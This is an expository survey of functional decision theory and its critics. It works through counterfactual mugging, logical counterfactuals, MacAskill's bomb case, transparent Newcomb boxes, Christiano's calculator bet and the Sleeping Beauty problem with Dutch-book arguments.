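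An agent who forgets only the observations downstream of her choice can act differently from one who uses the prior throughout. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a stranger asks the agent for $100 because a fair coin has landed tails. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay on tails. The result of the toss is not downstream of her choice, so an agent who forgets only downstream observations still knows that it was tails, and she refuses. An agent who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's formula gives heads its prior probability of one half. If the stranger is a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she pays.

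Under Hebbar's final recipe, the agent also never updates on observations, for a separate reason that concerns agents with copies. With that addition, the agent would pay the stranger as well. But if a calculation the agent has already done replaces the coin, Hebbar says that the agent pays only if she has also committed to ignoring its result.

### What replaces beliefs about one's own act

An EDT agent who is certain that she won't perform an act cannot evaluate it, at least on the usual definition of conditional probability. An FDT agent can, because she evaluates an output by setting the output variable to that value, which overrides whatever probability the value had before. For example, a hitchhiker who uses FDT and is certain that she will pay can still calculate that refusing has an expected loss of $990,000.

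An FDT agent's confidence about her own choice also gives her no reason to change it. In Newcomb's problem, she may be almost certain that she will take only the opaque box and 99% sure that it is full. She still does not expect to gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, because when she supposes that her function returns "both", the forecast changes too, and in that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

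Schwarz doubts that certainty is a problem for EDT. Some philosophers accept conditional probabilities even where the condition has probability zero. And even if an act's value is undefined, he sees no reason to conclude that every act with a defined value is better. If he is right, this advantage of FDT is smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but it would remain, because in the cosmic-ray case an EDT agent chooses badly even when all the probabilities are above zero.

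An FDT agent who chooses one output at a time may still need beliefs about her other outputs, as the copies in the red and blue rooms do. She can avoid this by choosing a complete policy.

For each output she considers, an FDT agent also has to know what would follow if her function returned it. At most one of these suppositions is true, and the others are impossible. If FDT returns "pay" on certain inputs, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to her outputs, she still has to reason about what the world would be like if a mathematical truth were false.

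Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT's rule with an operator that makes a mathematical statement true and adjusts everything else to fit. They then say it isn't clear how to define such an operator, and replace it with the graph G. If G already shows what depends on the function's output, the agent only has to follow the arrows. They think that finding out how to discover those arrows is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

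### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz argues that there are no good models for this kind of supposition, and he raises three worries. Mathematicians sometimes suppose falsehoods, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one. But they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the hitchhiker reasoned like this, she would conclude that if her function returned "refuse", the driver would leave her in the desert and also rescue her.

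He also doubts that her probabilities would still be coherent. While supposing that the function returns "refuse", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But arithmetic entails that the function returns "pay", to which she now gives a probability of zero. The laws of probability do not allow her to be certain of some premises and deny what they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, applies to FDT as well as CDT. But Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

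His last worry is about what the hitchhiker should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT returns "refuse" to her in the city. She also has to suppose something about what FDT returns in other cases, such as to someone whose friend asks for a loan to be repaid. If FDT would return "refuse" there too, the hitchhiker might choose to pay the driver because of the benefits of repaying friends, which have nothing to do with her situation. If it would not, we need an explanation of why one output changes in her supposition and the other doesn't.

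William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) by trying to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so the world he imagines has no atoms or electrons, and nothing in it has any value. Every output other than the true one would then be equally worthless. He concludes that FDT is less a decision theory than "a promissory note" until its proponents explain their suppositions.

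Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason competently in this way. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if it were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs much less than a general theory, since she only has to answer questions such as how a forecast of her act would change if her function had a different output. The comparison with mathematicians works well while she is still deliberating, because she does not know what her function will output, just as they do not know whether the conjecture is true. It works less well once she has finished and asks what would have happened if the output had been different, because she is then supposing something she knows to be false.

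The agent might be able to avoid impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why she doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses in this situation, which is possible because there could be such agents. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a related variant, in which she imagines using a different decision function, and found that it did not save them any work. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she also has to imagine that the predictor forecasts as if her function were the new one. Her supposition is no longer impossible, but she still has to know what else changes with it.

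*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, an essay that predates Hebbar's post, proposes that the agent erase information until several consistent possibilities remain. The hitchhiker erases what she knows about her own decision, and also her knowledge that she is in the city, since this reveals something about her decision. If the driver predicts perfectly, two consistent possibilities remain: she is someone who pays and he rescues her, or she is someone who refuses and he leaves her in the desert. She prefers the first. The essay adds that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem to solve.

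This resembles Hebbar's forgetting, and it replaces an impossible supposition with ignorance, which is much easier to model. But the agent needs a rule for what to erase. If she erases too little, only one story is left, and if she erases too much, she may lose facts she needs. Under Hebbar's rule, the agent forgets whatever is downstream of her choice. She needs the graph to apply this rule, so we still have to explain where the arrows come from.

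### Finding the arrows

A common reply to these objections is that causal graphs are no better off. A causal arrow represents what would change under an intervention, and it is hard to explain what an intervention is without mentioning causes. Some causal decision theorists appeal instead to the closest possible world in which the agent acts differently, but then they have to say which world is closest.

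The reply has some force against a critic who readily uses causal graphs. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the two kinds of graph are not equally well founded, because Pearl has explained how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. A researcher can flip a switch repeatedly to see whether the light changes, but she can't run a trial in which a given function returns a different output on the same input.

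The two sides also disagree about whether CDT needs impossible suppositions of its own. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function's output stays the same, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong answer. Schwarz denies this. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines a possible situation in which her decision function returns "one box" and the contents of the boxes are unchanged. He adds that Pearl's theory plausibly needs no impossible propositions for ordinary options, and that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT certainly do not.

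Hebbar tries to supply what is missing by defining logical dependence through patterns of conditional independence, which statisticians often use to infer causal structure. The termite letter shows how this could work. The owner's output and the termites are independent until she learns whether the letter has come, and then they are correlated. Among graphs that link the letter to each of the other two but do not link those two directly, only the one with both arrows pointing at the letter fits this pattern, so the probabilities alone determine the direction of the arrows.

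The method works less well on Newcomb's problem. The agent's output is correlated with the forecast, and the forecast with the contents of the box. Once the forecast is known, the output gives no further evidence about the contents. These probabilities fit a graph in which the forecast depends on the output just as well as one in which the output depends on the forecast. With only these three variables, the method cannot establish which way the arrow between output and forecast points, and that arrow matters most to the case for one-boxing. Hebbar grants that several graphs can fit the same probabilities, but he expects real situations to contain enough other variables to rule out the wrong ones.

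He also has to deal with facts that the agent already knows. If she is certain of two mathematical facts, she assigns both probability 1, so they show no correlation. He suggests that she could return to an earlier state in which she was still uncertain. For example, she could consult the earlier estimates of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Another suggestion is to count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share some structure, which she could in principle check even if she knows both facts. A reader objected that this measure detects only positive dependence, because having a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove.

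An agent could not yet follow any of this mechanically. In Hebbar's recipe, the agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, then revises it until the independence relations are correct. Hebbar says that a proper formalisation would not need the guess.

### When two systems run the same procedure

Even with an account of impossible suppositions, the agent would have to know which systems around her run her decision function. MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about which systems do. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, but if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, both calculators do the same calculation and differ only in notation. The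 physical processes are the same on either interpretation. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how one chooses to interpret the predictor, so under FDT the number of boxes she should take depends on that choice too.

Looser interpretations make the problem worse. Physical states can be matched to computational states in many ways, so on most accounts of computation, one physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the structure of FDT, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

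Most predictors do not run anything like the agent's decision function. MacAskill's example is a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural interpretation, an FDT agent regards this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Proponents can accept that answer, but MacAskill thinks they then lose much of the motivation for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor worked. He also objects that there is no sharp boundary between a mere correlation and a prediction. One could start with a simple physical process correlated with people's choices and gradually make it more complex until it amounts to a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

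Some systems reason roughly as the agent does, and so fall between an exact simulation and a crude correlation. Her sister may think much as she does, and a skilled human predictor may have a simplified picture of her. The agent needs to know whether their functions would return something else if hers did. She could rely on conditional credences, such as her credence that her sister will cooperate given that she herself does, but then FDT begins to look like EDT without updating, which its proponents want to avoid. If she doesn't rely on them, it is unclear what else could answer the question.

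A pragmatic version of FDT from 2026 gives up the search for a general definition of "the same algorithm". The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for a relabelling of inputs and outputs that makes some process in the world match her own decision procedure. For the two calculators, adding or removing the minus sign is enough, and she doesn't have to decide what the sign means. If she finds a match she could benefit from, she supposes that the other process changes with her choice, and weights this supposition by her credence that the match is real. Otherwise she follows CDT.

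In Newcomb's problem, let m be an agent's credence that the predictor's model matches her own procedure exactly. If it does not match, she treats the contents of the box as fixed. The expected gain from taking one box instead of two is m × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so with these stakes she takes one box if m is above 1 in 1,000, even if she thinks a match is unlikely. The switch that MacAskill objects to still occurs, but now at the point where her credence crosses a threshold, as in any theory that tells agents to maximise expected utility.

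She also has a reason to treat simulations and genes differently. She can test a simulation on many inputs and check that it gives her own answer to each. A gene stays the same whatever problem she faces, so it cannot match a procedure that gives different answers to different problems. Nobody has found a usable match between a person's decisions and the US economy.

This version gives definite answers in many standard cases, but two agents in the same situation may choose differently because one is better at finding matches. The tests also show only that two processes have agreed on the inputs tried so far. When the agent evaluates her options, she adds the assumption that they would still agree if her procedure returned something else. This assumption is natural for a faithful simulation, but much less so for a driver who is merely good at reading faces.

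## Acting against what one has seen: transparent boxes and the bomb

An agent who evaluates her options with her prior will sometimes choose an act that she knows will leave her worse off than another would. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is a mild example. The agent sees that both boxes are full, because the predictor forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both full.

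An EDT agent updates on seeing the million, so she takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. His accuracy only affects how often she sees the million. If he is right 99% of the time, she finds the large box empty in 99 cases out of 100.

An FDT agent uses the accuracy, q, even though she can see what the predictor did. If the large box is empty, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Her two options on seeing it full are worth:

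- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000
- Both boxes: (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000

With q at 0.99, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. Taking one box is better whenever q is above 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%. Two FDT agents could therefore see the same full boxes and choose differently because one thinks the predictor is right 50.1% of the time and the other thinks he is guessing.

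Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people would call it rational to take both boxes here. They reply that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think the agent should pay the driver who rescued her. They suggest that the intuitions differ because of framing, since the money in the box is vivid and cheating a rescuer feels like a betrayal. But if people think she should pay because she owes the driver, their intuition about that case doesn't support FDT either.

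### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which ignoring what one has seen has worse consequences. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, he explains that he predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life ahead of her, and nobody will predict her choices again.

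An EDT agent pays the $100, and so does a CDT agent. An FDT agent takes Left. To see why, let e be the predictor's error rate, and let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Suppose the simulation also saw a bomb, and that she would take Left if it were empty. Judged by her prior, her options on seeing the bomb have these expected losses:

- Left: e × D
- Right: (1 − e) × $100

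Because e is tiny, she takes Left if e × D is less than about $100. At MacAskill's error rate, she takes Left and burns unless death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. The figures below assume that death is as bad as losing $10 million.

| Error rate | Expected loss from a policy of taking Left | Expected loss from a policy of taking Right | FDT agent who sees the bomb | EDT agent who sees the bomb |
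|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $99.90 | Right | Right |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $99.99 | Right | Right |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $100 | Left | Right |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | far less than a cent | $100 | Left | Right |

The FDT agent switches at an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. The rows differ only in how likely a mistake was before the predictor made his forecast, and the bomb is equally visible and deadly in all of them.

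Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same consequence in a less exotic case, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to his victim, unless she pays him $1,000. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. If he wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent who receives the demand therefore refuses, knowing that he has misjudged her and that she will lose the million. If his error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, evidently a slip.)

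### Good dispositions and rational acts

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this, because expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty and this agent has none.

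MacAskill argues that a similar principle would cover near-certainty, in reply to the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything. A simple calculation supports this. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, an agent who updates will prefer Left only if she thinks the chance of a real bomb is below 1 in 100,000, and she can't reasonably think that while looking at the bomb and holding the note.

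An EDT agent always satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, because once she is certain of the state of the world, her act can't give her any evidence about it. Updating leads her to pay for the termite letter, but also to avoid the bomb. An updateful FDT agent would also stay certain that there is a bomb in Left, and would take Right. The FDT agent burns because she keeps her prior, not because she intervenes on her decision function.

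MacAskill agrees that it can be good to be the sort of person who takes Left, but he thinks a decision theorist should evaluate dispositions and acts separately, each by its own consequences. An agent who expects to meet this predictor should become a left-taker if she can. If she succeeds and then sees the bomb, it was rational for her to acquire the disposition, but it is irrational to act on it. Taking Left has no further benefit in his case, because no predictors remain and nobody is left to care about her reputation.

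Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. In the transparent-box case, an EDT agent would pay up to $979,010 before the forecast to bind herself to leaving $1,000 behind. In the bomb case, before the predictor runs his simulation, she would pay almost $100 to bind herself to taking Left. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself to an act and yet, if she is unbound, rationally do the opposite later.

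MacAskill's distinction is coherent, but an agent who adopts it can't both be certain to do what is best for her once she sees the boxes and have the disposition that would have got them filled. She has to bind herself by some other means or accept an average of $11,000 instead of $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that agents benefit from having the disposition, which MacAskill never denied, but they still need a reason why an agent who can no longer benefit from it should act on it.

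### A loss that almost never happens

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to MacAskill, emphasises that out of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, one burns and all the others keep their $100. It quotes a commenter who compares MacAskill's objection to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, makes a similar comparison with a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that it was a bad bet.

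Both comparisons leave out the main difficulty, which is that the agent chooses after she has seen the bomb. The passenger and the gambler chose before they knew the outcome. The agent is more like a passenger on a falling plane who can buy a parachute for $100, and who should buy it however safe flying is. A defender of FDT can point out that willingness to buy a parachute doesn't make planes fall, while willingness to take Right leads the predictor to plant the bomb. This explains why agents who take Left do better on average, but the agent who sees the bomb already knows that hers isn't an average case.

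Demski's more principled answer is that a decision problem should come with a procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over the whole procedure. The predictor's error rate is part of MacAskill's description, so Demski thinks he is entitled to use it. If MacAskill had said only that Left is fatal and Right costs $100, an FDT agent would have no reason to take Left. EDT and CDT agents treat the two descriptions as the same problem, because they consider the prior irrelevant once they have the evidence. Demski's answer clarifies the disagreement, but someone who thinks the agent should update will not accept his way of judging agents.

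Another commenter remarks that an agent who sees the bomb has more probably been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose she began with a one-in-a-million suspicion that he was a fraud who tossed a coin. If she is a left-taker, seeing the bomb should make her almost certain of it. An FDT agent doesn't act on that new belief, but her suspicion was already part of her prior, and it raises the overall chance that a left-taker meets a bomb to about 1 in 2 million. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, taking Left has an expected loss of about $5, which is less than the $100 cost of Right, so she still takes Left. She takes Right if her prior suspicion of fraud was above about 1 in 50,000. Most people would be at least that suspicious, so an FDT agent with ordinary doubts would survive. MacAskill's case rules out those doubts by stipulation, and the agent who survives still does so because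 of a prior doubt, not because she saw the bomb.

### Whether the agent is the simulation

Since the predictor ran a simulation, an agent who sees a bomb might wonder whether she is the simulated copy. If so, taking Left harms nobody and causes the predictor to leave the real box empty.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that this depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would certainly have taken that box, so a bomb there now means the predictor made a mistake. How the real agent responds to a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, so even an FDT agent takes Right. The case is a problem for FDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

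Suppose it did, and that the agent cares only about what happens to the real person, even if she herself is the copy. If she updates and then considers only what her act will cause, her choice depends on what she already expects to do:

- If she expects to take Left, she reasons that the copy always sees a bomb and the real person almost never does. She is almost certainly the copy, so she takes Left.
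- If she expects to take Right, she reasons that the copy and the real person both see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left has an even chance of saving the real person $100 and an even chance of killing her, so she takes Right.

Whichever box this agent expects to take, her expectation leads her to take it. The possibility that she is a simulation therefore gives her a reason to take Left only if she was already confident that she would.

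An EDT agent with the same concern for the real person would take Left whatever she expected, if the predictor was accurate enough. Taking Left would give her strong evidence that she is the copy and that the real box is empty. MacAskill's claim that EDT recommends Right therefore assumes that she is sure she is real.

The reply also assumes that the copy cares about the real person. The same commenter considers an agent who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the copy, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right, however confident she is that she is the copy. The commenter adds that updateless decision theory can't represent these preferences, because it ranks complete histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". In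 effect, an agent who follows it has to care about her copies.

Someone answers that even a selfish person would, before opening her eyes, want to bind herself to taking Left. The commenter replies that she didn't bind herself, and that given her selfish preferences it is now rational for her to take Right. They are again arguing about whether an agent should act on a commitment she never made.

Many predictors don't use simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that their predictor might rely on a mental model or on notes on scratch paper, and an agent has little reason to think she might be a set of notes. One commenter suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious, but a defence of FDT that relied on this would also need a theory of consciousness.

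### Situations that a choice rules out

Soares has a further reply, which doesn't require the agent to doubt that she is real. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, he argues that agents make decisions by making bad outcomes contradictory. In a deterministic world, an agent will perform only one of the acts she considers, so a full enough description of her and her surroundings would contradict any story in which she performs a different one.

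If the predictor is infallible, nobody ever takes both transparent boxes after finding them full, so no one receives the $1,001,000 that an EDT agent hopes for. To make his forecast, the predictor has to consider what the agent would do if she saw a full box. If she would take both, he makes sure that she never sees one. Soares suggests that an agent in such a case should think of herself as not yet knowing whether her situation is consistent, and should choose so that the bad situations turn out to be impossible.

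Two readers argue about this idea in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. One says that a decision procedure has a definite response to any observation, even one that nobody ever makes, so the agent can't conclude that a full box exists just because she sees one. The other replies that if something is happening to him, it is real by definition.

The second reader seems to be right about anyone who has experiences. If nobody can experience an impossible situation, an agent who experiences a full box when the predictor is infallible can infer that her situation is possible, and therefore that she will take only one box. If the experience might instead belong to a figure in the predictor's imagination, Soares's reply becomes the simulation reply and has the same problems.

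The reply is even weaker in the bomb case, because MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes. An agent can see the bomb and take Left without contradicting the description of the case, because she is the one left-taker in a trillion trillion whom the predictor got wrong. Her choice can't make her situation impossible, so she can argue only that it was unlikely.

### Who ends up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by pointing to its results. In the transparent problem, FDT agents leave with far more on average than EDT agents. But the comparison changes if we count only people who have seen the same thing, as it did with the homeowners who hold a termite letter. Among people who find both boxes full, those who take both leave with $1,001,000 and those who take one leave with $1,000,000. Among people who see the bomb, those who take Right lose $100 and those who take Left die.

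A third way to group people is by everything their act can't cause. For each of four cases, the table shows which choice goes with a better average outcome under each of the three groupings.

| People compared | Newcomb, opaque box | Transparent boxes, both full | Termite letter | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who enters the problem | one box | one box | refuse | Left |
| Those who have seen the same evidence | one box | both boxes | pay | Right |
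| Those for whom everything the act can't cause is also the same | both boxes | both boxes | refuse | Right |

The rows match the recommendations of FDT, EDT and CDT. A critic who uses the results for all homeowners to show that EDT agents are wrong to pay for the termite letter should therefore explain why he doesn't count everyone who enters the bomb problem. A causal decision theorist can explain this, because he uses the bottom row in both problems. A defender of FDT can say that the top row is the fairest because an agent's policy doesn't affect whether she is in that group. But the top row leaves out what an agent has learned about herself by seeing the bomb.

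The top row doesn't always favour FDT either. In the smoking lesion problem, people who refrain do much better on average than people who smoke, because fewer of them have the lesion, yet an FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares must have a different comparison in mind when they say that the agent who does best will smoke and take one box. They could imagine a lottery that assigns decision theories to people at random, in which case the lesion would be equally common in every group and smokers would do better.

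In the other problems, which theory wins under such a lottery depends on when someone chooses to hold it. If people receive their decision theories before the predictor studies them, one-boxers end up richer and people who take Left save $100. If they receive their theories after he has filled the boxes, people who take both boxes end up $1,000 richer, and people who take Left die whenever there is a bomb in it.

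Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what decision theory a parent would want their daughter to follow. They think it would be great news that she follows FDT. MacAskill answers that it depends on what the parent knows. If his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT, since she would then refrain from smoking, and people who refrain are less likely to have the gene. If a predictor had already filled her boxes and he knew what was in them, he would hope that she follows CDT. Good news is also EDT's test for choosing an act, so asking what would be good news is an odd way to show that EDT is mistaken.

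Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays people for believing in EDT. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a problem could punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That rule mentions only acts, but the agent would always lose. The bomb seems to be a fair problem by their informal standard, so the restriction doesn't help them with it.

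Demski states the claim more exactly: FDT is meant to recommend the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior that defines the problem. MacAskill objects that someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches would then have to choose avocado, even after tasting both avocado and hummus and finding that she prefers hummus. Demski easily answers that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, so she chooses hummus. But his standard judges every policy by the prior, and the dispute over the bomb case is about whether the prior should still count.

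He also argues that if EDT and CDT agents could choose a decision theory for future problems, they would choose FDT over their own in many of the standard cases, while an FDT agent would keep hers. This asymmetry is better evidence for FDT than comparing how rich the agents get, because it uses each theory's own standard. But it applies to problems that still lie ahead. If an EDT agent can choose a theory when the bomb is already in front of her, she keeps EDT for this decision and pays the $100.

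## Counting the evidence twice when many copies decide alike

The bomb case favours acting on what one has seen, but some simple bets favour not updating on it, at least for an agent who treats her choice as evidence about what others like her will choose. Nobody predicts her choice in these bets, yet if she follows EDT and updates, she can count one piece of evidence twice.

### The calculator bet

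Paul Christiano's example is a bet on a mathematical statement, X, such as the claim that some square number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. The agent's prior for X is 50%. Her calculator gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and it has displayed "true". She can take a bet that wins her $1 if X is true and loses her $1,000 if it is false. If she cares only about her own money, she should decline, because the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

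Christiano makes four assumptions under which an EDT agent accepts:

- She is impartial. She cares about the total that she and all her copies win, not about who wins it.
- The universe is so large that many copies of her, N in all, face exactly this decision with calculators of their own.
- She treats uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, so she can have a credence in X and update it.
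- She updates on what she has seen, and only then compares her expected utility given that she bets with her expected utility given that she declines.

Copies whose calculators also display "true" are in exactly her position, so she expects them to choose as she does. If X is true, there are 0.99N of them, and by betting they win $0.99N in total. If X is false, there are 0.01N of them, and they lose $10N. The bet is therefore worth:

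- If she updates first: 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = +$0.88N
- If she uses her prior: 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.5N

The calculator's answer enters the upper sum twice. It raises her odds on X from 1:1 to 99:1. It also determines how many copies bet with her, which is 99 times as many if X is true. She multiplies these factors, so she would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as though she were 99.99% sure of X. If she uses her prior, the answer enters only through the number of copies. She then risks at most $99, which is the right limit for a calculator that is 99% reliable.

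The double counting disappears if she cares only about her own winnings or has no copies. It also disappears if each copy bets on a separate coin toss instead of a shared fact X, because the copies who see "true" then win and lose in the same proportions whether or not she wins.

The copies lose money as a group by taking this bet. If they face it on a thousand such statements, half of them true, they win $495N on the true ones and lose $5,000N on the false ones. A defender of the bet could say that the number of copies who bet with the agent depends on X, and that she is right to count it, but that doesn't change the group's losses.

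Another response is that she has left out the copies whose calculators display "false". Suppose they can make the mirror-image bet against X, and she expects them to choose as she does. If everyone bets, 0.99N copies win $1 each and 0.01N lose $1,000 each, whether or not X is true. The total is −$9.01N, so she declines whatever her credence in X. This response works only if she treats her choice as evidence about the choices of people who have seen something different, and that assumption causes problems in other cases.

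### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually discuss double counting through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to the literature in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

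Halfers answer 1/2, because Sleeping Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. The dispute is still active. *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) gives a new argument against halfers who follow David Lewis, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position.

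Each answer follows from a general rule about evidence about one's own place in the world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent weights her prior credence in each world by the number of observers there who have her evidence. If each awakening counts as an observer, tails has two and heads has one, so Beauty's credence in tails is 2/3. Under minimal SSA, she uses evidence only to rule out worlds where nobody has it. Her evidence rules out neither result, so her credence in tails stays at 1/2.

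SIA and minimal SSA also give different credences in the calculator case. SIA gives X a credence of 99%, because 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true. Under minimal SSA, the agent's credence in X stays at 50%, because in a large enough universe somebody sees "true" whether or not X is true. An EDT agent who uses minimal SSA therefore declines the bet.

Now suppose that at each awakening, Beauty can bet on tails. She wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses some larger amount, L, if it landed heads. She is sure that she will choose alike on both days. If she follows EDT and SIA, the bet is worth

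(2/3) × 2 × $1 − (1/3) × L,

which is above zero as long as L is less than $4. She bets at odds of 4:1. Judged on Sunday, the policy of betting is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × L, so she should stop at $2.

| Decision theory and belief | Credence in tails | Wins she counts if tails | Most she would risk to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfer | 1/2 | 1 | $1 |
| CDT, thirder | 2/3 | 1 | $2 |
| EDT, halfer | 1/2 | 2 | $2 |
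| EDT, thirder | 2/3 | 2 | $4 |

The extra awakening should be counted once in the expected value calculation. A thirder counts it in her credence, and an EDT agent counts it in her winnings, so a thirder who follows EDT counts it twice. A halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it at all.

A thirder who follows EDT can go wrong even when she faces only one kind of choice and can't lose anything. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example in which Beauty chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, a policy of choosing Left is worth 2.5 and one of choosing Right is worth 2. When she wakes, the thirder values Left at (1/3) × 5 = 1.67 and Right at (2/3) × 2 × 2 = 2.67, so she chooses Right, which is the worse policy by her own prior.

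### A sure loss from two bets

Someone who knows that Beauty bets at 4:1 can take her money with certainty. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose the agent money whatever happens, even though she finds each one acceptable when she gets the offer. It is diachronic if the offers come at different times. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) constructs a diachronic Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. One bet comes on Sunday and another at every awakening. Briggs adds a small sweetener, 10 cents in these figures, so that Beauty strictly prefers taking each bet to declining it.

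| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Waking bet, Monday | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| Waking bet, Tuesday | asleep | +$5.10 |
| **Total** | **−$4.70** | **−$4.70** |

On Sunday, Beauty thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so the Sunday bet is worth 15 cents to her. When she wakes, her credence in tails is 2/3, and she expects to win twice if the coin landed tails. The waking bet is then worth (2/3) × $10.20 − (1/3) × $19.90, or about 17 cents. (Briggs prints a higher value, which is also positive.) She accepts every offer and ends up $4.70 poorer however the coin landed. As the sweetener shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches $5.

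Briggs argues that such a set of bets proves nothing if the agent accepts them only because she is misinformed about when they will come. Joseph Halpern had proposed a Dutch book against thirders in which the bookie makes his later offer only on Monday. If Beauty knew this, she would realise on getting the offer that it was Monday, her credence in heads would return to 1/2, and she would refuse. Briggs's bets avoid this problem because they meet a condition proposed by Christopher Hitchcock, that the bookie sleeps when Beauty does and takes the same drug. He then can't tell the awakenings apart either, so he has to make the same offer at each one.

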